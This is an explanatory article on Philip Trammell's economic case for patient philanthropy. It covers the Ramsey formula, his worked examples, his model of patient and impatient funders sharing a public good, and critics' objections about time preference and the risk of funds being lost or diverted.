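# Philip Trammell's research on patient philanthropy and the Patient Philanthropy Fund

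## Why impatience makes it pay to give later

Patient philanthropy means investing money meant for charity and giving it away later, perhaps after decades or centuries, in the expectation that it will do more good then. Every donor can either spend money to help someone this year or invest it and have more to give next year, though the cost of helping may also have risen by then. The economist Philip Trammell has argued that donors who care about future people as much as present ones should usually invest, and the charity Founders Pledge drew on his work when it set up the Patient Philanthropy Fund in October 2021.

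Trammell graduated from Brown University in 2015 in economics and mathematics. He began working on the question at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute while he was an economics graduate student at the university. According to his Effective Altruism Forum profile, he is now a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab.

Trammell has made his case in several versions. The first public one was a talk in June 2019, *Philanthropy Timing and the Hinge of History*, at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In a technical draft that followed, *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) concluded that on standard assumptions patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. The version that reached most people was a long interview for the careers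 charity 80,000 Hours, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), published on 17 March 2020. The hosts, Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel, had recorded it several months earlier, and Wiblin warned listeners that Trammell would by then have put plenty of small things differently, so its figures are best taken as illustrations. In the academic version, *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Working Paper No. 9-2021 of the Global Priorities Institute, Trammell (2021) asked what happens when funders of unequal patience pay for the same good. He also wrote a long, less formal document, *Patient Philanthropy in an Impatient World*. *A simple case for patient philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, refers readers to that document for its discussion of how the importance of the present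 moment may change over time.

### How impatience gets into the interest rate

The argument needs four quantities:

- Pure time preference (δ) is the yearly rate at which someone counts wellbeing for less merely because it comes later.
- The interest rate (r) is the yearly real return on invested money, after inflation. Trammell treats it as a single low-risk rate, though in reality every asset has its own return and its own risk.
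- The growth rate (g) is the yearly rate at which consumption, or the economy, grows.
- Curvature (η) measures how fast an extra unit of spending loses value as spending rises.

Curvature, the least familiar of these, is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person spends more. Economists commonly take that value to be proportional to 1/c^η, where c is the amount she spends and η measures the curvature. With η = 1, or logarithmic utility, someone who spends twice as much gets half as much value from an extra dollar. With η = 2, she gets a quarter as much.

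The formula that ties the four together goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey. As Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, explain, Ramsey did not write it down in his 1928 paper on saving, but it follows from the attitude to saving he set out there:

r = δ + ηg

Someone with a dollar can spend it now, or lend it and spend 1 + r dollars next year. By then she will be richer by a factor of 1 + g, so each dollar will be worth less to her by a factor of (1 + g)^η. She also discounts next year's wellbeing by a factor of 1 + δ simply because it comes later. She is indifferent between the two options when 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η, which for small yearly rates is approximately the formula above. If the interest rate were higher, she would save more, and if it were lower, she would save less or borrow. The long-term interest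 rate therefore depends on what Beard and Kaczmarek call the marginal saver, the person who is just indifferent between saving and borrowing. Her impatience raises the rate whether or not it is morally defensible. Ramsey thought it was not, and that δ would be zero in an ideal world.

A donor may want to help people like her but have no pure time preference. He still accepts the second term, because people are getting richer and the cost of improving someone's life by a given amount therefore rises by about ηg a year. His money has to grow at least that fast, and it grows faster, at r. The difference between the two rates is δ, the beneficiaries' own impatience. He earns this difference every year he stays invested, even though he doesn't share their impatience.

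In Trammell's example for Wiblin and colleagues, the interest rate is 6% and helping someone gets 4% more expensive each year, as it would with growth of 2% and a curvature of 2. People are indifferent between a dollar now and $1.06 next year because they discount their future wellbeing by 2% a year. A patient donor who waits one year can do just under 2% more good (1.06 divided by 1.04), and this gain compounds. Over a century, his money grows about 340-fold and the cost of helping about 50-fold, so he can do nearly seven times as much good as at the start. After two centuries, he can do about 45 times as much.

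Headline investment returns overstate the gain from waiting. Trammell pointed out in the interview that the US stock market had returned over 7% a year in real terms for a hundred years, which doubles money about every decade and multiplies it by 1,024 in a century. He said any reason for spending now has to clear that hurdle. But in the 6% example, most of the fund's growth only offsets the rising cost of doing good, and the advantage comes entirely from δ. The argument therefore doesn't depend on continued economic growth. If growth stopped, r would fall to δ and the fund would grow slowly, but the cost of helping would stop rising too, so the gap between the two growth rates would stay the same. Trammell told the hosts that all that matters is that impatience continues.

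"Impatience" here means both that people discount their own later wellbeing and that they care less about their descendants than about themselves. Trammell called the second perhaps even more important, and it must be for any plan that runs for centuries, since the people who save at the start will not be alive at the end. In recent comments, Trammell states the core assumption as beneficiaries having a positive rate of pure time preference, imperfect concern for later generations, or both.

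Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, compares two ways of giving $10 billion to the poor. One donor invests the money in an index fund for a hundred years and then hands it over. The other hands it over now, and the recipients put it in the same fund. Both routes end with the same sum, but the second leaves the recipients in charge. Trammell replies that the second route isn't available in practice, because the recipients would save too little. He thinks a donor should serve both the recipients and the generations after them, which means being "more patient than they prefer". The argument therefore involves overruling living recipients for the benefit of later generations. Someone who thinks a donor should defer to the recipients' own choices will reject it, however large the compound gains.

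Trammell also limits his advice to the next dollar. He says that people should delay spending on global poverty "on the current margin", but denies that the best total to spend today is zero. The gain from waiting exists only because impatient people hold most of the world's wealth. As patient investors lend to them and come to own more, Trammell expects that gain to shrink and eventually vanish. He told the podcast's hosts that this was a reason to think the present is an unusually good time to save.

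### Giving to the rich in 279 years

A donor who cares about the world's poorest people could object that some poor countries are growing faster than the interest rate, so the chance to help people at today's low cost is disappearing. In two hundred years, nobody may be poor by present standards. In the interview, Trammell accepted this objection for the sake of argument. He assumed that poverty ends, poor countries catch up completely, and future donors can give only to ordinary investors in rich countries. He calculated that a sum invested today and given to those investors in about 279 years would still create more welfare than the same sum given to the world's poorest now.

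Money that earns 4.4% a year for 279 years multiplies about 165,000 times, while people whose incomes rise 2% a year become about 250 times richer over the same period. Trammell chose a return well below 7% because the US record has survivorship bias. It leaves out the stock markets that wars and revolutions wiped out.

Under logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth 1/250 as much to someone 250 times richer, so the later gift does about 660 times (165,000/250) as much good as giving the original sum to a rich-country investor today. Trammell wanted to compare the later gift with one to the world's poorest today, so the result depends on how much poorer they are than the investor. If their incomes were 660 times lower, a gift made after 279 years would do as much good as one made to them now. If their incomes were 100 times lower, that point would come after about 198 years.

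Trammell said the future gift just barely wins after 279 years, but when he gave the example he did not state the curvature or the income gap behind it. One natural set of values reproduces his figures almost exactly: η = 1.2, a pure time preference of 2% and a hundredfold income gap. The Ramsey formula then gives his return, r = 2% + 1.2 × 2% = 4.4%. A dollar is worth 100^1.2, or about 251, times as much to the poor person as to the investor, so the donor has to make up a factor of 251. A gain of 2% a year does that in 279 years. This reconstruction from his numbers adds and subtracts rates as the formula does; strict annual compounding moves the date to about 286 years.

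The date is very sensitive to the curvature, η. If η rises to 1.5 while the 4.4% return, the 2% growth and the hundredfold gap stay the same, the wait becomes about 520 years. With η = 2 it is about 2,700 years, because growth then explains 4 of the 4.4 percentage points of interest and leaves hardly any impatience for the donor to exploit. If η is a little higher still, the gift to the future rich never catches up. How much a donor stands to gain therefore depends on how much of the interest rate is δ, which he can't learn from bond prices or from the fact that interest rates exceed growth.

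Trammell acknowledged that the example assumes utilitarianism, which counts a unit of welfare the same whoever receives it, so it fails for someone who gives extra moral weight to the badly off. It also assumes that more spending keeps adding at least a little to welfare, even at incomes far beyond any yet seen. He was not recommending that anyone give money to the rich of the twenty-fourth century. "I just think it puts a bound on the argument," he said. If even a deliberately poor use of the money eventually beats one of the best present uses, a donor who waits and chooses sensibly should beat that present use sooner.

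### Leases and shares of world wealth

Some goods do not become more plentiful as the world gets richer. Land is limited, and only one side can win a political contest. A donor's influence over such things depends on his share of the world's wealth, so the relevant comparison is between r and g.

Trammell used the hundred-year lease to show how cheaply an investor can buy control of land in the distant future. Such a lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright, so an investor who buys the freehold and immediately sells a hundred-year lease pays a net price of about 10% for the land from year 100 onward. For the price of one plot, he could secure ten plots from that point on. If the same ratio held for the following century, control from year 200 onward would cost about 1%. Trammell did not suggest that land is the best long-term investment. He used the lease to illustrate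 how patient people can let impatient people have the near term, which is what they care about, and gain more say over what comes later.

Wiblin compared how much a fund could grow over 200 years in absolute terms and as a share of world wealth. At 7% a year, it grows about 750,000-fold in absolute terms. If r is two percentage points above g, its share of world wealth grows about 52-fold. Having 52 times the relative weight in a political campaign is a great deal, though far less than the absolute growth. The two figures do not quite belong to one scenario, since together they imply a world economy growing at 5% a year for two centuries, but the contrast is real.

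The Ramsey formula implies that r − g = δ + (η − 1)g, where δ is the rate of impatience and η is the curvature of the utility function. Under logarithmic utility, η = 1, so the fund's share of wealth grows at the rate of impatience. If η is higher, r can exceed g even when nobody is impatient. The fund's share would then rise every year, but a donor trying to raise people's welfare would gain nothing by waiting.

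Trammell differs here from the economist Robin Hanson, the best-known earlier advocate of saving to give. Hanson had written for some years about charitable saving over centuries, and gave a lecture on it in 2018, "Long Legacies and Fights". As Trammell reads him, Hanson's condition for waiting was that the interest rate be positive, or that it exceed the growth rate. Trammell's own condition, for donors who want to raise people's consumption, is that the interest rate include the beneficiaries' pure time preference, which a positive rate need not do. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the new part of his work was the attempt at a reasonably formal model of saving over such periods. Apart from Hanson's work, earlier discussion among effective altruists had mostly dealt with global poverty over a decade or so.

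### What later donors will know

Trammell's second reason for waiting, which would hold even at an interest rate of zero, is that later donors should know more. A donor two hundred years ago could not have paid for bed nets against malaria, and nobody then understood that germs cause disease. Looking back over a thousand years, Trammell said, we tend to think that thoughtful donors today would do more good with the money than the people who held it at the time, and by the same reasoning we should expect our successors to do better than us. He added that donors are still learning. Development economics is only a few decades old, and development economists have already changed their minds more than once about how far to rely on randomised trials. Concern for farmed animals is a recent cause for philanthropists, and the study of how to influence the very long term is newer still. Trammell also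 hopes that a fund that waits can catch a pivotal moment, when money can change the long-term future unusually much.

The hosts were less sure. Wiblin asked whether a careful donor in 1960 or 1900 would have done worse than one today, and mentioned nuclear weapons as something such a donor might have worked on. Trammell replied that hindsight makes this look easier than it was. A donor at the time could not have picked out the people who turned out to be right, just as we cannot tell which of today's projects will look wise in fifty years. Lempel then pointed out that preventing nuclear war might well have been a top priority for a globally minded donor in the fifties or sixties, that foundations did work on it then, and that eliminating smallpox was another big priority. These examples count against Trammell's reply, because people could identify them without hindsight. He accepted that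 there were arguments on both sides and said the question was hard to quantify.

Lempel also gave some evidence for waiting. Many people in the effective altruism movement, himself included, had quite different priorities ten years earlier. A good number had moved from global health to reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. People who have changed their minds that much in one decade should not be confident that their priorities will stay the same over the next few. Trammell agreed, but said this argument would not always apply, since views will settle at some point. He suggested that donors should perhaps start giving if a hundred years pass without a new consideration of that importance. He had not derived the figure from a model, and hoped someone would build one using the theory of optimal stopping, the mathematics of when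 to stop searching and commit.

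## How a patient funder should act when others are impatient

A donor seldom funds a cause alone. Governments, foundations and members of the public all fund medical research, for example, and everyone who cares about a disease benefits from the research, whoever pays. Economists call a shared benefit like this a public good. A donor who plans to wait has to consider how the other funders will respond, because they may spend faster now if they expect him to take over later. Trammell's 2021 working paper centers on this problem.

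Trammell started from a 1986 result by the economist Theodore Bergstrom and colleagues about funders who give only once. Suppose two foundations care about both schools and clinics, but one is slightly keener on schools. They cannot both be content to fund both causes. If the keener foundation thinks another dollar would do equal good in either place, the other thinks clinics need it more and moves money there. The keener foundation then moves money back to schools, and this continues until at least one of them stops funding one of the causes. Funders with similar tastes can therefore end up paying for almost entirely separate projects. Trammell treats the same cause in different years as different projects. A patient and an impatient funder agree about the cause but disagree about how much its later years matter, so they end up funding it in different years.

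### One funder

Trammell's model has one public good, and its value at any moment depends only on funders' total spending on it at that moment. The curvature η is constant, so doubling the total always lowers the value of the next dollar by the same proportion. Each funder has a fixed budget and a constant rate of pure time preference δ. The funders decide only when to spend, in continuous time with no end date.

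A funder who is alone should spend this share of the remaining wealth each year:

(δ − r(1 − η)) / η

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the result to Ramsey and this way of writing it to Trammell. Under logarithmic utility (η = 1), the share of wealth to spend each year is simply δ, whatever the interest rate. An impatient funder with δ = 2% therefore spends 2% a year, while a patient funder with δ = 0.2% spends 0.2%, and his fund grows by 4.8% a year if he earns 5%. With η = 2 and the same return, the shares are much closer, at 3.5% and 2.6%, because spending very little in the early years loses more utility when η is higher, even for someone who doesn't discount the later years.

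Under logarithmic utility, a funder with δ = 0 would never spend anything, because waiting another year would always look better. Setting δ to 0.2%, as in these examples, avoids this and can represent a small yearly chance that the fund, or everyone it might have helped, will be gone.

### When the patient funder takes over

Trammell begins the two-funder case with a funder who gives for the "warm glow", a term from the economist James Andreoni. This funder cares only about their own giving, while the other funder cares about the total. The case is a simple introduction because the warm-glow funder ignores what the other does. Researchers have also often observed warm-glow giving among real donors.

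Suppose a patient funder and an impatient one each have $100 million, invested at 5%, for research on the same disease, and the impatient one gives 2% of her remaining assets every year whatever anyone else does. (The dollar amounts and dates are illustrative calculations for η = 1, not figures from Trammell's paper.) Her spending grows by 3% a year, while the patient funder's money grows by 5%, so his next dollar does more good the longer he holds it. After subtracting his annual discount rate of 0.2%, he gains 1.8% a year by waiting. He should spend nothing for about 110 years and then start adding to her grants.

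Now let both funders care about the total, and let them commit to their spending plans at the same moment. In equilibrium, where neither gains by changing only their own plan, she pays for everything up to some date T and he pays for everything afterwards. Three conditions fix the date:

- Before T, she spreads her budget as she would spread any budget, so her spending grows at r − δ, here 3% a year.
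- From T onwards, he is the only funder and spends 0.2% of his wealth a year.
- Total spending does not jump at T. If it fell, she would gain by holding some money back until after the handover. If it rose, he would gain by starting earlier.

It is easiest to measure all spending in today's dollars, which means dividing by the interest earned since the start. In these terms, his spending begins at δP·BP, where B is a budget and P marks the patient funder. Hers falls at the rate δI, with I for impatient, until it reaches that level at T, so it must have begun at δP·BP·e^(δI·T). Her spending between the start and T has to add up to her budget BI, which gives

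T = ln(1 + δI·BI / (δP·BP)) / δI

The time until the handover, T, does not depend on the interest rate. With equal budgets, it is about 120 years. The impatient funder spends $2.2 million in the first year, slightly more than the $2 million she would have spent alone, because she knows the patient funder will cover the later years. By the handover, she is spending about $80 million a year and has run out of money. His $100 million has grown to about $40 billion, and 0.2% of that is also about $80 million.

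Trammell calls the usual assumption that all funders discount at one rate "knife-edge", meaning that the slightest departure from it changes what people do. By the formula, if the patient funder's rate is 1.9% and the other's is 2%, the patient funder gives nothing for 36 years. Yet a dollar that he holds until the handover is worth only about 4% more to him than one he spends today. Waiting does much more good only when the difference in patience is large.

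In another model, the size of the difference in patience has more effect on how funders behave. Bhattacharya, Tokovenko and Sardana (2017), in *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good*, studied a good, such as a bridge, that people can use only when it is complete. They found that contributions, and contributors' reactions to one another, depend crucially on how far apart the rates of impatience are. Trammell wrote that, apart from work on bargaining, he knew of only one other paper on the theory of such contribution games that even mentioned unequal patience, and he seems to have missed this one.

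### The advantage of spending first

Trammell's next version lets the impatient funder commit to a plan before the patient one chooses his. She can now rely on him to fund the research once her money runs out. In the example with equal budgets, her best plan is to spend about $2.5 million in the first year and run out after 81 years instead of 120. By then she is spending $28 million a year, and he takes over at under $12 million a year. He would have liked her to make the money last, but he can't change her plan.

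The table gives the patient funder's wait in each version, for the same two rates of impatience and η = 1.

| Patient funder's budget | Impatient funder gives for the warm glow | Both commit at once | Impatient funder commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the other's | no wait | 35 years | 17 years |
| Equal | 110 years | 120 years | 81 years |
| 1% of the other's | 340 years | 345 years | 300 years |

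Trammell shows that when both funders care about the total, each of the two commitment games has a single equilibrium, which is inefficient because another pair of plans would suit both funders better. For example, suppose the funders have equal budgets and commit simultaneously. If the impatient funder holds back one of her first dollars until year 120, she loses nothing by her own standards, since she has already spread her money so that a dollar is worth the same to her at any date before the handover. The delay makes that dollar almost nine times as valuable to the patient funder. In return, he can bring a dollar forward from year 220 to year 120, which makes it six times as valuable to her and loses him nothing by his own standards. Without coordination, the two funders spend too little in the middle period.

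In the last and most realistic version, the funders can fix this by reacting to each other. Neither commits to anything, and each follows a rule that sets its spending at every moment according to everything both have contributed so far. This dynamic game has many equilibria, some of them efficient, because a funder who breaks a cooperative pattern can expect the other to stop cooperating. Trammell contrasts separate funders, who have their own budgets and can do better, with committees that set one discount rate for a public project. The economists Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal found in 2018 that such committees generally reach inefficient results when members know that later meetings may revise their plans.

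Agranov, Kim and Yariv, in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, ran a laboratory experiment in which people with different discount rates played a coordination game repeatedly. When the difference was large, they often traded across time, with the impatient players taking the higher payoffs at first and the patient players taking them from then on. Even a small difference made coordination failure significantly less likely. The experiment shows that people can find this sort of bargain, but it doesn't test Trammell's model directly because the players weren't funding a public good.

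The impatient funder does better in the dynamic game than in the game where both funders commit at once. She prefers to spend early, and the patient funder cannot undo her spending. He might threaten never to fund the research if she spends her money too quickly, but once her money was gone, carrying out the threat would hurt a cause he cares about.

In his earlier draft, Trammell also let the patient funder subsidise later spending by his less patient partners, for example by offering to add to any grant they postpone. Trammell found that the patient funder often does best to invest everything until he can afford subsidies large enough to bring about the whole spending schedule he wants.

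### What the freedom to wait is worth

Until the handover, a dollar that the patient funder holds for t years is worth e^((δI − δP)t) times as much to him as a dollar spent today. If δI is 2% and δP is 0.2%, it is worth about six times as much after a century. This is the gain described earlier for a donor who helps impatient savers, but here it comes from the other funders' impatience.

The yearly gain is the same however rich the patient funder is, but a small funder can collect it for longer because he takes longer to become a large part of the cause's funding. If he and the impatient funder start with equal budgets, he collects it for 120 years, and a dollar becomes worth almost nine times as much. If he starts with $1 million against the other funder's $100 million, he collects it for 345 years, and a dollar becomes worth about 500 times as much.

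Trammell asks how much of the budget a funder would give up to spend on the schedule that suits his own patience, instead of one that suits a different level of patience. For an unusually patient funder, this amount approaches the entire budget as his share of total funding falls towards zero. In the $1 million example, someone who had to spend everything today would do at least as well with $2,000 and permission to wait until year 345, so he should be willing to give up 99.8% of the money for that permission. Trammell applies the result to payout minimums, laws that make charities spend a set share of their assets each year.

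An unusually impatient funder would gain much less from following her own schedule, because she cannot spend earlier than today. If she is tiny and everyone around her is patient, then with the same two rates she does ten times as much good, by her own standards, by spending immediately as by following their schedule, and she could not gain more than this however small she was. The patient funder's gain has no upper limit because the future in the model never ends.

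That endless future also makes the large multiples hard to take literally. At 5% for 345 years, $1 million becomes about $32 trillion, and the fund would start by spending some $63 billion a year on research into a single disease. The model assumes that the same formula gives the value of the first dollar of research and the billionth. A real cause may be solved or run out of useful projects long before then, and the patient funder would have to find another. A small funder whose partners are impatient has more to gain from waiting than a large one, and that qualitative result is much more reliable than the factor of 500.

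### Fifty years or a thousand

In reply to a listener's questions about the podcast, Trammell gave two estimates of how long a patient donor should wait before spending. In the first, a perfectly patient donor supports a narrow cause alongside one other funder, who starts with equal funds and is as impatient as people tend to be. Trammell thought the patient donor should start spending after about fifty years. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general would have to wait until they owned a large fraction of the world's wealth, which might take on the order of a thousand years. In both cases, the donor would start spending when the gain from further investment had fallen far enough to be balanced by risks such as extinction and expropriation (losing the invested money to seizure, taxation, lawsuits or theft). From then on, the donor would split their money between spending and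 investing to maintain that balance.

Fifty years is much less than the 120 in the worked example, and curvature can account for most of the difference. For any η, the formula for T is the same except that each δ is replaced by the share that the funder would spend each year if alone. The earlier reconstruction of Trammell's 279-year example used a return of 4.4%, a curvature (η) of 1.2 and 2% impatience. With these values and a patient funder whose rate of impatience is zero, the shares are 2.4% and 0.73%, and T is about 60 years. With a return of 5%, η = 2 and the original two rates of impatience, T is only 24 years. A patient funder who is unsure about η therefore doesn't know whether to wait for one generation or several.

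For human consumption in general, the "other funder" is everyone who spends money on themselves or their families. If a fund has $10 million and other people have $500 trillion, or 50 million times as much, the fund would wait almost exactly a thousand years under logarithmic utility and the original rates, which agrees with Trammell's estimate. The wait depends on the logarithm of the ratio of budgets, so a fund one-tenth the size would wait only 115 years longer.

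Trammell said that a donor with this plan would "probably never make it", though the plan maximises expected welfare. If the patient funder's 0.2% is a yearly chance of losing everything, he has a 79% chance of reaching year 120, a 50% chance of reaching year 345 and a 14% chance of reaching year 1,000. Most of the longest plan's value comes from an outcome that probably won't happen. A donor who maximises expected value accepts this, but one who wants to be reasonably confident of doing some good has reason to stop much earlier.

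In the working paper, Trammell considers patient funders who start out much poorer than impatient funders, equally rich, or much richer, and he concentrates on the poorer ones. He writes that the theory, taken to its logical conclusion, implies that patient donors who care equally about everyone should, at least in some circumstances, invest for centuries until they own a substantial share of global wealth. Economists had already found something similar for private consumption. Robert Becker showed in 1980 that the most patient members of a society can end up with all its wealth because they consume less and invest more. Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser found in 2005 that, as this happens, society comes to discount the future at the rate of its most patient members. According to Trammell, the effects are often more extreme when the money goes to public goods.

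### What the model leaves out

Budgets in the model are fixed, so nobody can respond to the patient funder by giving less and keeping more for themselves, as real donors and taxpayers can. Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning studied governments that are more patient than their citizens. Trammell draws the lesson that such a government often does better to subsidise its citizens' saving and tax their consumption than to save on their behalf, because they may respond by saving less themselves. A private fund can offer subsidies but cannot tax anyone. If other people stop funding the cause because the fund is growing, some of what it gains by waiting ends up as their private consumption.

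An impatient funder with a fixed budget also eventually runs out of money, whereas governments collect new taxes every year and new donors keep appearing. Under logarithmic utility, waiting is still better as long as the other funders' total spending grows more slowly than invested money, by a margin larger than the patient funder's own δ. This may not hold for a cause that is quickly becoming popular. If public spending on it grows by 8% a year while the fund earns 5%, a dollar does more good today, and the patient funder should spend early even though everyone else is impatient. Whether to wait can therefore differ between causes, and a funder can check this from a cause's recent budgets without measuring anyone's time preference.

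The simple model has no uncertainty either. Each funder knows how much money the others have and how patient they are. A constant δ can represent a steady risk of extinction or expropriation, but not a risk that changes over time or depends on what funders do. The model also has no years in which a given amount of spending on the good is unusually valuable. With equal budgets, the patient funder in the example would spend nothing before year 120, even if the best opportunity in a thousand years came in year 40. A fund that hopes to spend at a pivotal moment needs a rule that responds to events, but T is a date fixed at the start.

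## What the argument assumes, and the objections to it

Trammell's case assumes that interest rates partly reflect impatience that a donor should not share, that invested money will not be lost or diverted from its purpose, that the law allows a fund to delay spending, and that the delay benefits the people the money is meant to help. Critics have challenged all four assumptions.

### Impatience a donor should not share

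In a comment on the forum post *The case for ignoring the world's current*, Trammell conceded that patient philanthropy is a bad idea if ethics includes pure time preference, or if our duties to future generations are weak enough for some other reason.

Most moral philosophers think δ should be zero, including opponents of utilitarianism such as John Rawls. Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time doesn't make her more deserving or her needs less pressing. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, replies that we can care more about some people without thinking the others matter less in themselves. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. In the same way, people may be entitled to favour their children over their grandchildren, and their grandchildren over more distant descendants. Mogensen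 calls this discounting for kinship, and it would justify a positive δ.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had rejected the idea in less than a page in 1984. He argued that family ties make no difference to whether it is right to inflict grave harm, and that kinship could at most justify a discount rate that falls over time. Mogensen answers that special relationships do seem to matter to the morality of harm. He adds that large decisions change who will be born, so it is often unclear whether they harm any particular person in the distant future.

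Mogensen also sees a limit to his own argument, because kinship connects each of us to only some of the people alive. A stranger born later is no less important to us than a stranger born now, since we have no tie to either. Mogensen thinks this limit largely disappears when humanity decides something as a whole, as with climate policy. But a donor who buys bed nets for a country where he has no relatives is helping strangers whether he gives now or later, so kinship gives him no reason to give sooner. A mother in that country may still be right to put her children ahead of her great-great-grandchildren, which strengthens the objection that a donor who waits overrules the recipients.

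Some discounting reflects risk, and a donor can't ignore that part. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, modelled people who discount the future only because they might not live to see it. Each year humanity goes extinct with probability M, and if it survives, each person dies with probability m. Someone who cares only about herself multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m), so the two risks affect her in the same way. The head of a family in which births exactly replace deaths multiplies it by 1 − M alone, because her descendants will enjoy the money if she dies, but nobody will enjoy it after an extinction. M also stayed in the discount rate when they modelled the viewpoint of a gene, which passes only partly to each child, and that of a planner who adds up everyone's welfare.

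A patient donor therefore gains from m, the individual's risk of death, but not from M, the risk of extinction. Suppose that selfish savers face a 1.5% yearly risk of death and a 0.1% risk of extinction, the figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in his work on climate change. They discount by 1.6% a year, and the interest rate includes the full 1.6%. The donor doesn't mind if one saver dies and another takes her place, so he gains 1.5% a year. The remaining 0.1% only compensates him for the chance that nobody will be left to help. If savers learned that the extinction risk was 1%, interest rates would rise by 0.9 percentage points and his gain would stay at 1.5%.

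A donor gains less from waiting if he thinks extinction is more likely than savers do. Growiec and Prettner stress that people's beliefs about M determine how much they discount, and they think M is treated as roughly zero in political decisions. If savers also believe it is zero and the donor believes it is 0.5%, the interest rate includes no compensation for the risk, and his gain falls from 1.5% to 1%.

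Nobody can measure these components well. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted by about 33% a year on average, whereas macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. The forum post *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate* tried to infer the right rate for donors from other investors' behaviour and concluded that this can't be done. It added that a donor may not need a precise figure, since under some conditions he should give later whenever he discounts less than other people do. To know whether he does, he has to count every way the money could be lost.

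### Keeping the money and its purpose

A patient fund may be expropriated, or it may suffer value drift, when later trustees pursue aims the donor did not share. If the chance that one or the other happens is λ each year, the fund survives t years with probability e^(−λt). This reduces the expected value of a later gift exactly as adding λ to the donor's rate of pure time preference would. A donor who would otherwise gain 2% a year by waiting gains only 2% − λ. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that his argument about giving to the rich in 279 years fails if the rate of drift exceeds the part of the interest rate that reflects impatience.

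His own tentative figure was 0.5% a year, or an average life of about 200 years. He based it on a quick look at institutions founded over the past thousand years that had fairly clear values and explicitly meant to last. He left out family trusts, which had done badly. The table shows how much difference the figure makes for a donor who would gain 2% a year if the money were safe.

| Yearly chance of loss | Chance of lasting 200 years | Expected good after 200 years, compared with giving now |
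|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 45 times |
| 0.5% | 37% | 20 times |
| 1% | 14% | 7 times |
| 2% | 2% | the same |
| 4.6% | 0.01% | less than 1% |

Risks that all investors face matter less to the argument than risks that only charities face. Wiblin pointed out that interest rates have been high for as long as people have lent money, so it was odd to call the present a fleeting chance to save. Trammell answered that a saver in ancient Greece could expect to be pillaged every few years, and that lenders charged for this risk. But lenders don't charge for the chance that a charity's trustees will change their minds or that a legislature will turn against large charitable funds, so the donor has to subtract those risks from the expected return.

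Few people have deliberately tried to make a charitable gift grow for centuries. The best-known is Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to young tradesmen at 5% interest, spend most of the money on public works after a hundred years and let the rest grow for another hundred. Both funds lasted the full term, but in 1990 Boston's held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, well short of the roughly £4 million Franklin had projected for each. In the mid-twentieth century Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, set up trusts that were to accumulate income for 500 to 1,000 years and eventually pay for the government of Pennsylvania. The state's courts struck down the accumulation. In his 2020 draft, Trammell counted Franklin as a partial success and Holdeen as a comical failure, and thought there were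 too few such cases to support a conclusion.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues from history that long-lived funds rarely survive. He cites an estimate that 99% of organisations last less than a century, which implies a yearly loss rate of about 4.6%, the last row of the table. His main example is the waqf, an endowment under Islamic law that must serve its founder's chosen purpose for ever. He argues that there must have been tens of thousands of them and that very few survive. He knows of no surviving endowed institution from the Greco-Roman world. He also cites the estate of Wellington R. Burt, which lost about three-quarters of its real value over almost a century of American growth, without scandal or expropriation. Burt's was a private estate, but it shows that trustees can simply invest badly.

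Trammell replied that the waqfs did not fail independently, since one conquest can close every endowment in a region. If such a wave of closures has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, an endowment has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. But if its founder had split a billion dollars into a billion one-dollar endowments and one wave had destroyed them all, an observer who counted them separately would conclude that the chance of survival was below one in a billion. Branwen still disagreed, arguing that the real waqfs had separate managers, tasks and money, and that correlated failures make an estimate less certain without changing the percentage that failed.

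Trammell is right that thousands of failures may amount to only a few independent observations. If so, the record is compatible with a yearly risk low enough for his argument, but it doesn't show that the risk was low. His reply also weakens the case for dividing the money among separate funds, one of the remedies he discussed on the podcast. Wiblin had suggested splitting a fund whenever it grew too large, and Trammell imagined many donors with separate trusts and a shared plan. Separate trusts are less tempting targets than one large fund, but they offer little protection against a conquest or a change in the law that affects them all.

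Being large seems to have put charitable endowments at risk of losing their property in the past. Branwen notes that the Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before the Crown took its property. Trammell recalled, without exact figures, that waqfs came to own between a tenth and a third of Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and Persia. He was unsure whether the data showed that bigger funds were more likely to lose their money. Lempel worried that a successful patient fund would be unlike anything in the record, because society would react strongly to a charity that owned a noticeable share of the economy. If the yearly risk of losing the money does rise with a fund's size, then at some size it cancels the gain from waiting, and the donor should spend enough to stop the fund growing beyond that point. That would rule out waiting a thousand years to own much of the world, but it would hardly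 affect a modest fund that supports a narrow cause for a few decades.

Trammell's best argument about the risk of losing the fund is that uncertainty about it favours waiting. A fund with a known yearly risk of 2% has a 2% chance of lasting 200 years. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 4%, the average is the same, but the chance of lasting 200 years is about 50%, almost entirely because the risk might be zero. Uncertainty about returns favours waiting in the same way. Lempel objected that when the money survives and returns are high, the fund is rich and each dollar does less good. Trammell accepted this, and both agreed that it matters mainly for a fund that supplies much of its cause's money.

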